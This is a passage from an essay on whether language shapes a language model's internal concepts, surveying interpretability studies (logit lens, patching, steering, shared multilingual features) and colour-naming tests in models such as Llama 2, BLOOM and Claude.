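Unlike the Dani, a model trained only on text has no senses, so its concepts have to come from words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares language to a codebook that a community shares. Each word is a code that calls up content the speaker and listener already have, such as the look of a car. Text contains the codes and the relations among them, but not the content. A model can learn from text that navy is darker than sky blue, but it has to infer what either colour is like from the words used around their names.

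The argument is older than language models. Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill disagree. They think meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that a system can learn those relations from text. Xie and Alanwar point to people blind from birth, whose knowledge of what animals look like matches sighted people's on most dimensions but differs on colour. People can evidently learn more about appearances from language than the dictionary comparison suggests. But blind people also touch and hear animals, so the comparison with a model is imperfect.

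Another argument for the limit view is that a model has a fixed number of layers, so it has to write down long reasoning. Researchers who stress this mostly want to read the reasoning for signs of trouble, and they do not call themselves Whorfian. Their claim is about the length of a calculation, so it would apply equally to a model that reasoned in Russian, English or algebra.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a result that defenders of the limit view could also use. Researchers searched the hidden states of Claude, Anthropic's language model, for patterns that each make a particular word more likely to appear later. They gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" became active partway through the layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer, 8, contains that word. When the researchers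 swapped in the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. When they deleted the most active of these patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

Even Claude's silent reasoning, then, seems to depend on something close to words. But the search started from a list of words, so it could only find patterns associated with words, and other patterns might play the same role undetected. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, acknowledges that the basic method also misses concepts that take more than one token.

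Few people defend the full determinist claim for models. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) comes closer than most by remarking in passing that the abilities of large language models partly support the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, but it treats the matter as open. The arguments above also don't establish Whorf's claim, because they compare language in general with the senses, while his claim depends on differences between languages. A determinist would have to predict that a model trained only on English could not learn the boundary between *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue). That seems unlikely, because English texts often distinguish dark blue from light blue, as when they describe navy uniforms and pale skies.

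The defensible version predicts that distinctions people perceive but rarely write about will be missing or distorted in a model's hidden states. It also predicts that accuracy on long problems will fall sharply when a model cannot write down its steps.

### The shared-concepts view

The main argument for shared concepts is that they save space. Suppose a model handles 50 languages and has learned 20 facts about each of 10,000 concepts. Storing every fact separately in each language would take 10 million entries. Storing each fact once and linking each concept to a word in each language would take 200,000 facts and 500,000 links, or 700,000 entries. These figures are only an illustration, because real models don't store facts as entries in a list. But their weights are limited, so saving space still matters. Sharing concepts also lets a model use in Swahili what it learned from English.

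Anthropic researchers replaced Claude's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four prompts, and the same edit changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Claude was evidently using one representation of the country for all four questions. The experiment doesn't show that Claude also shares representations across languages, though doing so would avoid duplication in the same way.

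*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) puts the view in a form that researchers can test. It examines NLLB-200, a model from Meta that translates among 200 languages and uses a single network to read all of them. If $e_{c,\ell}$ is the hidden state for concept $c$ in language $\ell$, the proposal is that

$$e_{c,\ell} \approx \bar{e} + s_\ell + \mu_c.$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the average over all concepts and languages, $s_\ell$ is a shift shared by every word in a language, and $\mu_c$ depends only on the concept. If the formula held exactly, subtracting the English shift from "water" and the French shift from *eau* would leave the same row of numbers. The study tests the formula on 101 concepts in 135 languages. The concepts come from the Swadesh list, a standard list of basic vocabulary that linguists expect to find in almost any language, so the test favours finding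 shared concepts. The formula also has no natural place for *goluboy*, because it assumes that all languages name the same set of concepts.

The view is common among researchers who study how multilingual models work internally. *Under the Shadow of Babel* cites several of them, including Wu and colleagues, who call their version the semantic hub hypothesis. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) reports that shared concept spaces arise early in a model's training. It defines a concept as a mental representation that different languages express with different words. This definition suits the study of translation, but it excludes any concept that no language has a word for.

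Saving space can't be the whole explanation, because models that know only one language also end up alike. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compares three versions of BERT, an earlier kind of language model, trained separately on English, Chinese and French. Their representations of sentences shared an internal structure. A likely reason is that people write about much the same world in all three languages. This counts against determinism more directly than results from multilingual models do, since each of these models learned only one language. A broad similarity could still hide local differences, such as in how the models represent shades of blue.

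#### Thought without language in people

The shared-concepts view requires concepts to be separable from words, and studies of people with brain damage suggest that in humans they are. Aphasia is a loss of language, often after a stroke. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases in which people with severe aphasia had lost much of their vocabulary and grammar. Some could still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, plan, and work out what another person believed.

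Brain scans of healthy people also suggest that language and reasoning are separate. A network of areas in the left hemisphere responds when people understand or produce language, whether spoken, written or signed. It responds little when they do mathematics or logic, or read computer code. These tasks activate other areas instead. Conversely, some people with brain damage speak normally but have difficulty reasoning, so fluent language does not guarantee sound thought.

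Michalowski's *Separating logic and language* describes a later study, led by Fedorenko, of two people with severe aphasia. The participants saw two lists of numbers and had to work out the rule for getting from the first to the second, such as reversing the order of the digits. They then applied the rule to new lists. They did as well as a control group and could convey the rules with gestures or a sketch.

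Adults with aphasia learned a language before they lost it, so these cases do not show that people could acquire the same abilities without one. Fedorenko and colleagues respond by pointing to deaf children whose hearing parents know no sign language, and who may spend years with little or no access to language. These children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. However, teaching children a word such as "same" can help them solve problems about relations, which is some evidence that language helps people acquire such abilities. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that some kind of thinking may turn out to need language, but say that nobody has found one in adults so far.

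These findings apply only partly to models, because the deaf children could see and touch things, while a text-trained model has only language. The human evidence shows that a mind can keep concepts separate from words, which makes it more plausible that a model can too. It does not show that text alone can supply the concepts, or settle whether two languages share one store of concepts, which psychologists still debate for bilingual people.

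Xie and Alanwar nevertheless use the human case as a guide to designing models. Their codebook provides one of the best arguments for the limit view, but they conclude that a model should use language at its boundary and not in its internal processing. They accept that a model built that way would be harder to audit.

If the shared-concepts view is right, a sentence and its translation should produce similar hidden states in the middle layers, and a fact learned in one language should be available in the others. The purest form of the view also predicts that changing the reasoning language does not change the answer, as long as the model is competent in both languages.

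### The influence view

A model learns each language from text that particular people wrote about the things that concerned them. Suppose Russian advice on childcare warns about draughts more often than English advice does. Someone asks a model in English whether to open a nursery window, and the model reasons in Russian. Its reasoning will tend to resemble what Russian writers would say, so it is more likely to mention draughts. Once written, the warning becomes part of the input for its answer. The model could also have mentioned draughts when reasoning in English, but it would have been less likely to.

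Grammar could have a similar effect. *Universals in semantics* (von Fintel and Matthewson, 2008) cites the linguist Roman Jakobson's remark that languages differ essentially in what speakers must convey, not in what they can convey. A model reasoning in Russian, for example, would have to choose between the two words for blue, and its later sentences would build on that choice.

*Under the Shadow of Babel* looks for such habits in the order of causes and effects. Chinese writers usually put the cause first, while English writers commonly use either order. The study uses 400 short causal chains in matched Chinese and English versions, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", along with reversed versions that begin with the aroma. The model made more mistakes on reversed chains in Chinese, apparently because it treated whatever came first as the cause. It averaged about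 91 per cent in both languages, so a general weakness in Chinese is unlikely to explain the mistakes. The model was small, but larger ones also showed habits specific to each language.

The same study found that when the model reasoned correctly, its hidden states were very similar in the two languages. A model can therefore have concepts that are shared between languages and still tend to reach them differently in each.

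The main difficulty for the influence view is that a model may simply be worse at some languages. Xie and Alanwar cite a finding that translating a robot's instructions into another language cut its success by 30 to 50 per cent. That looks like poor comprehension and is little evidence of linguistic habits. To support the influence view, answers would have to shift in a direction predictable from the grammar or the texts, between languages that the model handles about equally well.

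### The beyond-words view

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words to talk about what happens inside AI systems. They picture human concepts $H$ and machine concepts $M$ as overlapping sets, with some of $M$ outside $H$. They expect even the concepts that seem shared to differ on closer inspection. For example, if a network has a unit that tracks how positive a text is, calling it a "sentiment" unit encourages people to assume that it matches the human concept.

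Their examples of concepts outside $H$ come from board games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised experts. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general pattern behind the move had not occurred to any human player. In chess, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, which shows that humans can understand some concepts that are new to them.

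The step from board games to language models is the weakest part of the case. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so nothing pushed its concepts towards human ones, whereas a language model learns from text in which people have already sorted things with their own words. Hewitt and colleagues take as a premise that models' concepts differ from human ones.

The premise could hold for language models too, partly because some of the text they learn from is not prose. When Claude reads the raw letters of a protein sequence, the word-linked patterns that Anthropic studied include one for the protein's biological function. The regularities in the letters that point to this function may have no name, even though the function does. Anthropic also found that word-linked patterns account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, though much of the rest handles routine work such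 as grammar rather than nameless concepts.

If the beyond-words view is right, researchers should find patterns in a model's hidden states that consistently affect its behaviour but that no short human phrase describes well.

#### The objection that scale will close the gap

Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that bigger models will come to share all human concepts, which would eliminate the mismatch. As models have progressed from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poems and code, the overlap between $M$ and $H$ has grown.

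They reply that one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and that people have no way to reason about why. They add that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, since people do not yet know how to do what such systems do. The second reply is stronger than the first, because the effect of a meaningless word may be a fault that engineers will fix. Training on human text may bring a model up to human concepts, but that is no reason to expect it to stop there. Even so, superhuman performance does not prove that a system has new concepts, since a pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person and multiplication is a familiar concept.

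#### The objection that existing words are enough

People often describe something new by combining words they already have, so a machine concept might need only a longer description rather than a new word. Hewitt and colleagues grant that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but think the description could be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

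This reply concedes a lot. If a description always exists, no machine concept is strictly beyond words, though some may have no convenient description. Convenience still matters, because a good notation makes some thoughts easier, even if they were all possible without it. *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages*, an essay about human languages, points out that people can multiply with Roman numerals but find it much easier with Arabic ones.

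Jerrold Katz's principle of effability addresses whether a description must exist at all. Von Fintel and Matthewson quote his 1976 wording: "Every proposition is the sense of some sentence in each natural language." A proposition is what a statement claims, which can be true or false whatever words express it. Katz also proposed a weaker principle, translatability, which says that any meaning one language can express, every other language can express too. The objection requires effability because translatability allows that some thoughts, and so perhaps some machine concepts, have no sentence in any language.

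*Philosophy and Translatability* (Enos, 2022) shows that Katz's case for effability was thin. Katz said that speakers almost always find a sentence for what they are thinking, and that when they have trouble, everyone blames the speaker and not the language. The linguist Edward Keenan replied by mentioning all the papers people start and never finish, where no one can say whether the writer or the language was at fault. Katz also argued that language fits human thought because both have a common biological basis, but this gives no reason to expect language to fit the hidden states of a machine.

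Katz thought effability would hold for other minds too. Enos notes Katz's claim that creatures cleverer than humans could use English or French to express propositions that humans cannot grasp. If Katz was right, there is an English sentence for every thought a machine could have, but human readers might not understand some of those sentences.

Effability also requires less of a language than the objection does. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined trying to translate "neutrinos lack mass" into a remote jungle language, and expected a speaker to coin words or stretch the meanings of old ones. Katz regarded this as a temporary gap in vocabulary that the speaker was free to fill. Hewitt and colleagues propose filling gaps in the same way, which is compatible with effability. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, a short defence of Katz, comes closer to the objection by arguing that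 people can define any new word with existing ones, as precisely as they like.

A language that lacks a word for something can often express it with a longer description. Pirahã, an Amazonian language, reportedly has no word for "most". Its speakers convey that they ate most of the fish by saying, roughly, that they ate a bigness of fish and left a smallness. Other words are harder to translate. In Burushaski, a language of Pakistan, *a-cho* means "my sibling of the same sex as me". A story in Burushaski can use the word while hiding the narrator's sex until the last line, but an English translator who writes "sibling" will probably give the surprise away. Von Fintel and Matthewson conclude that translatability fails in its strongest form. They find it reasonable to think that all languages can state the same core facts, but do not know how to make that claim precise.

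Hewitt and colleagues also count skills as concepts, but skills are not propositions. A chess book can describe every rule and many strategies without making its reader a grandmaster. Even if effability were true, people might not be able to acquire a machine's skill by reading about it.

The objection could also be true but of no practical use. An English speaker could describe a hidden state completely by reading out its 4,096 numbers, but a listener would learn almost nothing about what it represents. The practical question is whether a description can be both short enough to use and good enough to capture the concept.

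Anthropic has a method that partly tests this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a hidden state in ordinary English and a second to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. The rebuilt states scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average hidden state and 1 means a perfect copy. Much of what a hidden state contains therefore fits into a few paragraphs of English. The missing part might include concepts that have no name, but it might also be trivial detail or a result of incomplete training, since scores were still rising as training went on. The descriptions also contain false details, such as a king the original text never mentioned, so a good score does not mean that every sentence is true.

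### Where the views disagree

The shared-concepts, influence and beyond-words views can all be true at once. A model could have one store of concepts for all its languages, including some that no language names, and still reach different conclusions in Russian and in English because its chain of thought follows different habits in each. The claim that long reasoning has to be written down is compatible with all three views, since it does not depend on which concepts the model has.

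The views conflict only in their stronger versions. If text supplies all of a model's concepts and limits them to what people have put into words, the beyond-words view is false. If one language determined a model's concepts, those concepts could not be common to all its languages. If a model used words only for input and output, and no language's patterns affected the steps between, there would be little for the influence view to explain.

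Four questions separate the views:

- **Whose concepts are inside the model?** They might be common to all its languages, as the shared-concepts view holds, or they might mainly follow one language, most likely English.
- **Does switching the reasoning language change the answer?** The influence view predicts a consistent shift even where the model is equally competent in both languages. The strict shared-concepts view predicts none.
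- **Can a model report a concept that has no name?** Hewitt and colleagues think new words would help, and have tried adding some to a model. If a model can use a concept but cannot report it in any words, old or new, language limits what it can say without limiting what it can represent.
- **How much of its reasoning does a model have to write down?** The more it can work out silently in its hidden states, the weaker the limit view becomes, and the less a reader can learn from the chain of thought.

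## Whether a model's internal concepts belong to one language

If a model is asked the question about the two blues in Russian and answers in Russian, its hidden states in between might represent the colours in a form that belongs to no language, in a form that is effectively English, or in a shared form that leans towards English. The idea that models effectively work in English is popular. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 Estonian news story about a machine that "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian".

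If a model's internal concepts are effectively English, the model could lose the difference between the Russian words *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue) before it answers, because English has one everyday word for both. Such a model would resemble a monolingual English speaker, even if it could write in many languages.

### The logit lens

Researchers usually use the logit lens to tell whether a hidden state is "English". A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. A model normally applies its output step only after the last layer. But hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply that step at an earlier layer, comparing the hidden state there with the row of numbers for each token. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones the model would be most likely to write next if the remaining layers did nothing.

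Wendler and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023. One of their prompts lists four French words, each with its Chinese translation, and then gives *fleur* without one. The correct next token is 花, the Chinese word for flower. In the early layers, the lens returns nothing relevant. Around the middle layers it returns "flower", although the prompt contains no English. 花 overtakes "flower" only near the final layers, and the model then writes it.

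They repeated the test with 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three stages. Up to layer 40, the lens gave nearly equal probabilities to all 32,000 tokens. From layer 41 to layer 70, the probability was concentrated on a few tokens, and English dominated. Chinese became dominant in the last ten layers. English made up 89.7 per cent of the model's training text and Chinese only 0.13 per cent.

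For most languages, the English word also appeared first when the model only had to repeat a word. For Chinese, however, the Chinese token became more likely at the same time as the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's token list is part of the reason, since all their Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 13 per cent of the Russian ones.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" (Wendler et al., 2024) suggests that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. It does not conclude that the model translates into English and back, because the hidden states in those layers aligned only weakly with the output vectors for any tokens. Most of their content therefore had no bearing on the next word and did not show up in the logit lens, which decodes hidden states into tokens.

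### Whole sentences and other training mixes

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the lens to four newer models as they wrote whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* first appeared in its hidden states as "water", "lake" and "sun". The grammatical words *du* and *le* did not first appear in English.

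When the four models generated Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in the hidden states for 71 per cent of Gemma 2's words, 69 per cent of Mixtral's, 55 per cent of Llama 3.1's and 41 per cent of Aya 23's. Gemma is the least multilingual of the four, and Aya, which was trained on 23 languages, is the most. Schut and colleagues conclude that models select their content words in an English-centred space. Whorf, however, cared more about grammar than about vocabulary, and Llama and Aya showed the least sign of English in grammatical words.

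If the middle layers look English because of the training text, those of a model trained mostly on Chinese should look Chinese. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found this in Baichuan-2. When it read English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words, and became closer to English words only in the later layers. When Llama 2 and Llama 3 read Chinese text, their middle layers were closer to English words.

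They also tested BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced across languages. No language dominated its middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Yet across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, BLOOM's hidden states for a sentence and its translation were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. BLOOM therefore seems to have concepts shared by English and Chinese that the lens cannot match to words in either language.

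The shared space extends beyond human languages. Wu and colleagues found that the hidden states for "5+3" were more similar to those for "five plus three" and "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different result.

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 with a small version of BLOOM on 2,619 facts, such as the capital of Canada. English made up 31.3 per cent of BLOOM's training text. From the middle layers upwards, the lens showed mainly English in Llama 2 but a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in BLOOM. Llama 2 was also more than ten times larger, so the training mix may not explain the whole difference.

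In both models, hidden states for the same question in two languages became very similar in the middle layers. Their similarity reached about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. All the questions ended with "The answer is:" or its translation, which could have inflated the figure, so Wang and colleagues also compared questions about different facts. In Llama 2, the similarity between questions about different facts began to fall at about layer 12, while the similarity between questions about the same fact stayed high until layer 28. The similarity therefore reflected the fact as well as the wording.

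Wang and colleagues found that a model can represent the right answer but fail to report it in the language of the question. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but wrote the Chinese for "Toronto". When the researchers bypassed the last layers with a simple shortcut, the models' answers became more accurate and more consistent across languages.

### How a neutral concept can look English

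The main objection to this evidence is that the logit lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary. Its probabilities always add up to 1, so some tokens receive probability even if the hidden state doesn't represent a word. A concept that belongs to no language could therefore look English if its strongest links are to the model's English words.

This example uses invented numbers and is based on a sketch by Wendler and colleagues. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The first is the strength of the concept "flower", the second is the language to write in (negative for English, positive for Chinese), and the third is something later layers need, such as the position in a list. Halfway through the model, the hidden state is $(10, 0, 8)$. The row for the token "flower" is $(1, -1, 0)$ and the row for 花 is $(0.7, 1, 0)$. The English row has the larger first number because the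 model saw that word far more often in training.

Multiplying and adding gives "flower" a score of 10 and 花 a score of 7. If these are the only two tokens, the output step converts the scores to probabilities of 95 per cent and 5 per cent. The lens shows English even though the number for language is zero. If a later layer raises that number to 5, the score for "flower" falls to 5, the score for 花 rises to 12, and 花 gets 99.9 per cent. The third number does not affect either score because both rows have a zero in that position.

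The lens can also be badly calibrated at earlier layers, because training fits the output step to the last layer only, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out. According to *PatchLens* (2026), the lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may not be what the model uses. For example, a token that ranks first at layer 10 may not affect what the model goes on to do.

Some researchers prefer a "tuned" lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from each earlier layer. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because a lens trained to predict the Chinese answer would learn to convert any English in the earlier layers into Chinese, hiding the English they were testing for. The dispute was still unresolved in September 2026, as the title of *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) suggests.

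### Copying a hidden state into another prompt

Patching is a better test because it changes the model's computation. A researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies a hidden state from the first run into the second. Any change in the second run's output must come from the copied state, whether or not that state resembles a word.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, asked Llama 2 to translate the German for "book" into Italian in one prompt and the French for "lemon" into Chinese in another. They copied the hidden state of the last token from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. The table shows the usual result for the 32-layer version, with layers numbered from 0.

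| Layer of the copy | What the second run wrote | What the copied state had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | nothing |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian (*limone*) | the language |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian (*libro*) | the language and the concept |

In the middle rows, the language changed but the concept did not, so the two can vary separately. Llama 2 had determined the output language before the concept reached the last token. This order does not always hold, since Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual recall that found the opposite order.

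The experiment still left open whether the model had one concept of a book or a separate one for each language. Dumas and colleagues separated these possibilities by averaging. If a hidden state is roughly a common part plus a shift for the language plus a part for the concept, as in the formula from *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, then averaging one concept over $k$ languages gives

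$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{c,\ell_i} \approx \bar{e} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{\ell_i} + \mu_c.$$

Averaging mixes the shifts $s$ together but preserves the concept $\mu_c$. If each language had its own concept of a book, the average would be a mixture of different concepts that the model could not use.

One experiment averaged the hidden states for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and replaced the hidden state for "lemon" with the result. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book" an even higher probability than when the replacement came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this increase. The result also held in several other models, including a version of Aya 23. *When Meanings Meet* applies this kind of patching at successive points in a model's training to see when shared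 concepts appear.

This is strong evidence against a separate store of concepts for each language, at least for simple concepts such as books and lemons. Dumas and colleagues did not test words that exist in only one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. The experiment also does not rule out an English-centred space, because averaging the five words would also do no harm if the model had already turned them all into something close to the English "book".

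### Steering with English

Steering adds numbers to a hidden state instead of replacing it. To make a model write about love, for example, a researcher can subtract its hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love" and add the difference to its hidden states as it writes.

Schut and colleagues used this method to get models to mention a given topic in English, French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. Differences calculated from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that in a language-neutral space, every language should work about equally well.

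That is the best causal evidence for an English-centred space, but it has another possible explanation. The averaging experiment suggests that hidden states from any single language contain some noise. A model trained on far more English than Dutch probably has less noise in its English hidden states, so English would give a more accurate measurement of a concept even if it belongs to neither language.

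Other results from the same study point towards shared concepts. Schut and colleagues blended the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in two languages. Varying the proportions mostly changed the language of the answer and had little effect on accuracy. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found, in tests covering 19 languages, that English examples helped models more when their hidden states were shifted towards the language of the question. Both findings suggest that a model stores much of the difference between languages separately from the content.

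### Features and neurons that languages share

A different approach is to look for parts of a model that are active in several languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. They traced how patterns in the model's hidden states, which they call features, activated one another. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language. Together they activated a feature for largeness, which later steps turned into a word in the language of the question.

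The researchers then edited the parts one at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question, French or Chinese. English still had an advantage, because the features for largeness were linked more directly to the English word than to the French or Chinese ones.

Larger models seem to share a greater proportion of their features between languages. Anthropic reports that the proportion in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model. Sharing may also increase as a model reads further into a text. In preliminary work, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared English paragraphs with their French translations and found more shared features in the last sentence than in the first. Tests with one-word prompts may therefore underestimate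 sharing. However, tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and the tools may introduce patterns that aren't in the model.

In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied neurons (single rows or columns of a model's weights) in 20 models, using English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They counted a neuron as important for a language if switching it off noticeably changed the model's output for sentences in that language. Often fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were important by this measure. Switching those off seriously damaged the model, while switching off the same number at random did almost no damage.

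Newer models had a higher ratio of neurons that mattered in all six languages to neurons that did not. Within a series of similar models, this ratio rose with scores on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92. That correlation is limited evidence because some series, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, contributed only three points. The categories are also rough. A neuron that matters in five of the six languages counts as "exclusive", and one that matters in all six might only handle punctuation. The study supports the idea that models rely more on shared parts as they improve, but it does not show that those parts represent concepts.

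### Traces of language at every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) found that the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, contain signs of which language the model is reading, which one might not expect if concepts are common to all languages. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the hidden states within each sentence. At the first, middle and last layers, at least 98 per cent of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

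They also trained a simple classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the hidden states. It scored between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer, where 1 is perfect. The middle layers were hardly worse than the first.

This refutes the idea, at least for this model, that a model removes language information and adds it back at the end. It does not refute shared concepts, as Martins and Dunn acknowledge. The formula for shared concepts includes a shift $s_\ell$ for each language, so a classifier should be able to detect the language even if concepts are shared. Averaging over thousands of sentences also makes the language easier to detect, because it cancels out the sentences' different contents and leaves the shift.

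dnhkng's blog post *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* gives almost the opposite impression. It compares how four newer and much larger models represent 64 sentences, one per topic for eight topics in eight languages. In the middle layers, the representation of a Hindi sentence about photosynthesis was more similar to that of a Japanese sentence about photosynthesis than to that of a Hindi sentence about cooking. The post concludes that models cleanly separate thought from language.

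However, the paper's own figures for one model, Qwen3.5, suggest that language mattered almost as much as topic overall, although topic mattered more in the middle layers. Average similarity was 0.829 for sentences that shared neither language nor topic, 0.891 for those in the same language and 0.902 for those on the same topic. Photosynthesis and soup are also very different topics, so a model could keep them apart in every language even if language affected finer distinctions, such as the boundary between two blues.

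*Under the Shadow of Babel* also measures attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes a new one, for the matched Chinese and English chains of cause and effect. In Chinese, the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B gave more weight to subjects and to words such as "once" and "if", while in English it gave more to verbs and to "then" and "therefore". Its accuracy on the reversed chains was about 77 per cent in Chinese and 88.5 per cent in English.

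Among correct answers, the hidden states at the end of the chain were more similar between an English sentence and its Chinese translation than between a Chinese sentence and its reversed version, so word order made more difference than language did. The comparison excludes wrong answers, so it does not test whether the representations also converged when the model failed. The difficulty with reversed Chinese chains may be a weakness of small models, since the four Qwen models with 7 billion or more parameters were slightly more accurate on reversed Chinese chains than on ordinary ones.

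### A mixture, and how to test it

The evidence best fits a mixture, in which models share concepts across languages but at least some favour English. Averaging a concept's representation over languages works, which it should not if each language had its own concepts. BLOOM's common representations are hard to explain if every model works in English. But Claude's features favour English, which they would not do in a perfectly neutral space.

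Two recent studies suggest that this bias goes beyond single words. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) finds, using both the logit lens and patching, that English and the Latin alphabet act as a default until a model commits to another language. In English-to-Russian tests, Cyrillic tokens had a probability of 10 per cent or less up to layer 23, then 38 per cent at layer 24 and 97 per cent at layer 33. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that when models' written reasoning was cut off early in 11 languages, the answer developed internally in much the same way in each, broadly following the pattern for English.

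It is still unclear whether the bias affects only how easily the model turns a concept into a word, or also which distinctions the concept contains. If it affects only the choice of word, the shared concept behind *siniy* is as precise as a Russian speaker's but has a stronger link to "blue" than to *siniy*. If it also affects the distinctions, the dominant language has shaped the concept itself, which would be a real Whorfian effect.

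Researchers could separate these cases by training two models that differ only in their dominant language. One would be trained mostly on English and the other mostly on Italian, which has separate everyday words for dark blue (*blu*) and light blue (*azzurro*). Both would also get the same smaller amounts of Russian and Greek, which divide blue in a similar way. Llama and Baichuan are not a fair comparison because they differ in much more than their main language.

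The researchers would then copy the hidden state for *siniy* from a Russian prompt into a prompt that asks for a Greek colour word, and see whether the model writes the Greek word for dark blue or light blue. If the dominant language affects only the links to words, both models should choose the right word equally often, even though the lens might show "blue" in one and *blu* in the other. If it shapes the concepts, the English-trained model should confuse the two blues more often, though not necessarily every time, because English writers can still say "dark blue".

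## Colour categories in language models

A model biased towards English might lose the Russian distinction between *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue). Several groups of researchers have adapted the colour tests used on humans to see which distinctions models keep. They usually give a model a colour as a web code and ask it to name the colour or make a comparison. Some of the models were trained on both text and images, and others on text alone.

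### How much colour structure text contains

In an early study, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether colour terms that are close together in the perceptual colour space CIELAB are also close together in three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They took the 18 terms that Americans used most often when naming the 330 Munsell chips, and located each term in CIELAB by averaging the chips that people had given that name. They compared these locations with the models' hidden states for each term, including in short sentences such as "the skirt is red".

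The match was real but modest. In the short sentences, BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.24 with CIELAB. This means that BERT and CIELAB agree on which of two random pairs of colour terms is more alike about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. RoBERTa reached 0.33 when it processed the words on their own. Shuffling the colours among the terms removed the match. An older and much simpler method, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it occurs with, scored 0.23. Much of the colour structure in text therefore seems to come from simple statistics about which words appear together.

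Later models did much better. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours were from 0 to 1. They used 14 colours from a published human experiment, written as hex codes. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with people's, and the other two models, which had learned from text only, both had correlations above 0.6. When the colours were plotted so that those GPT-4 rated as similar lay close together, they formed the colour wheel.

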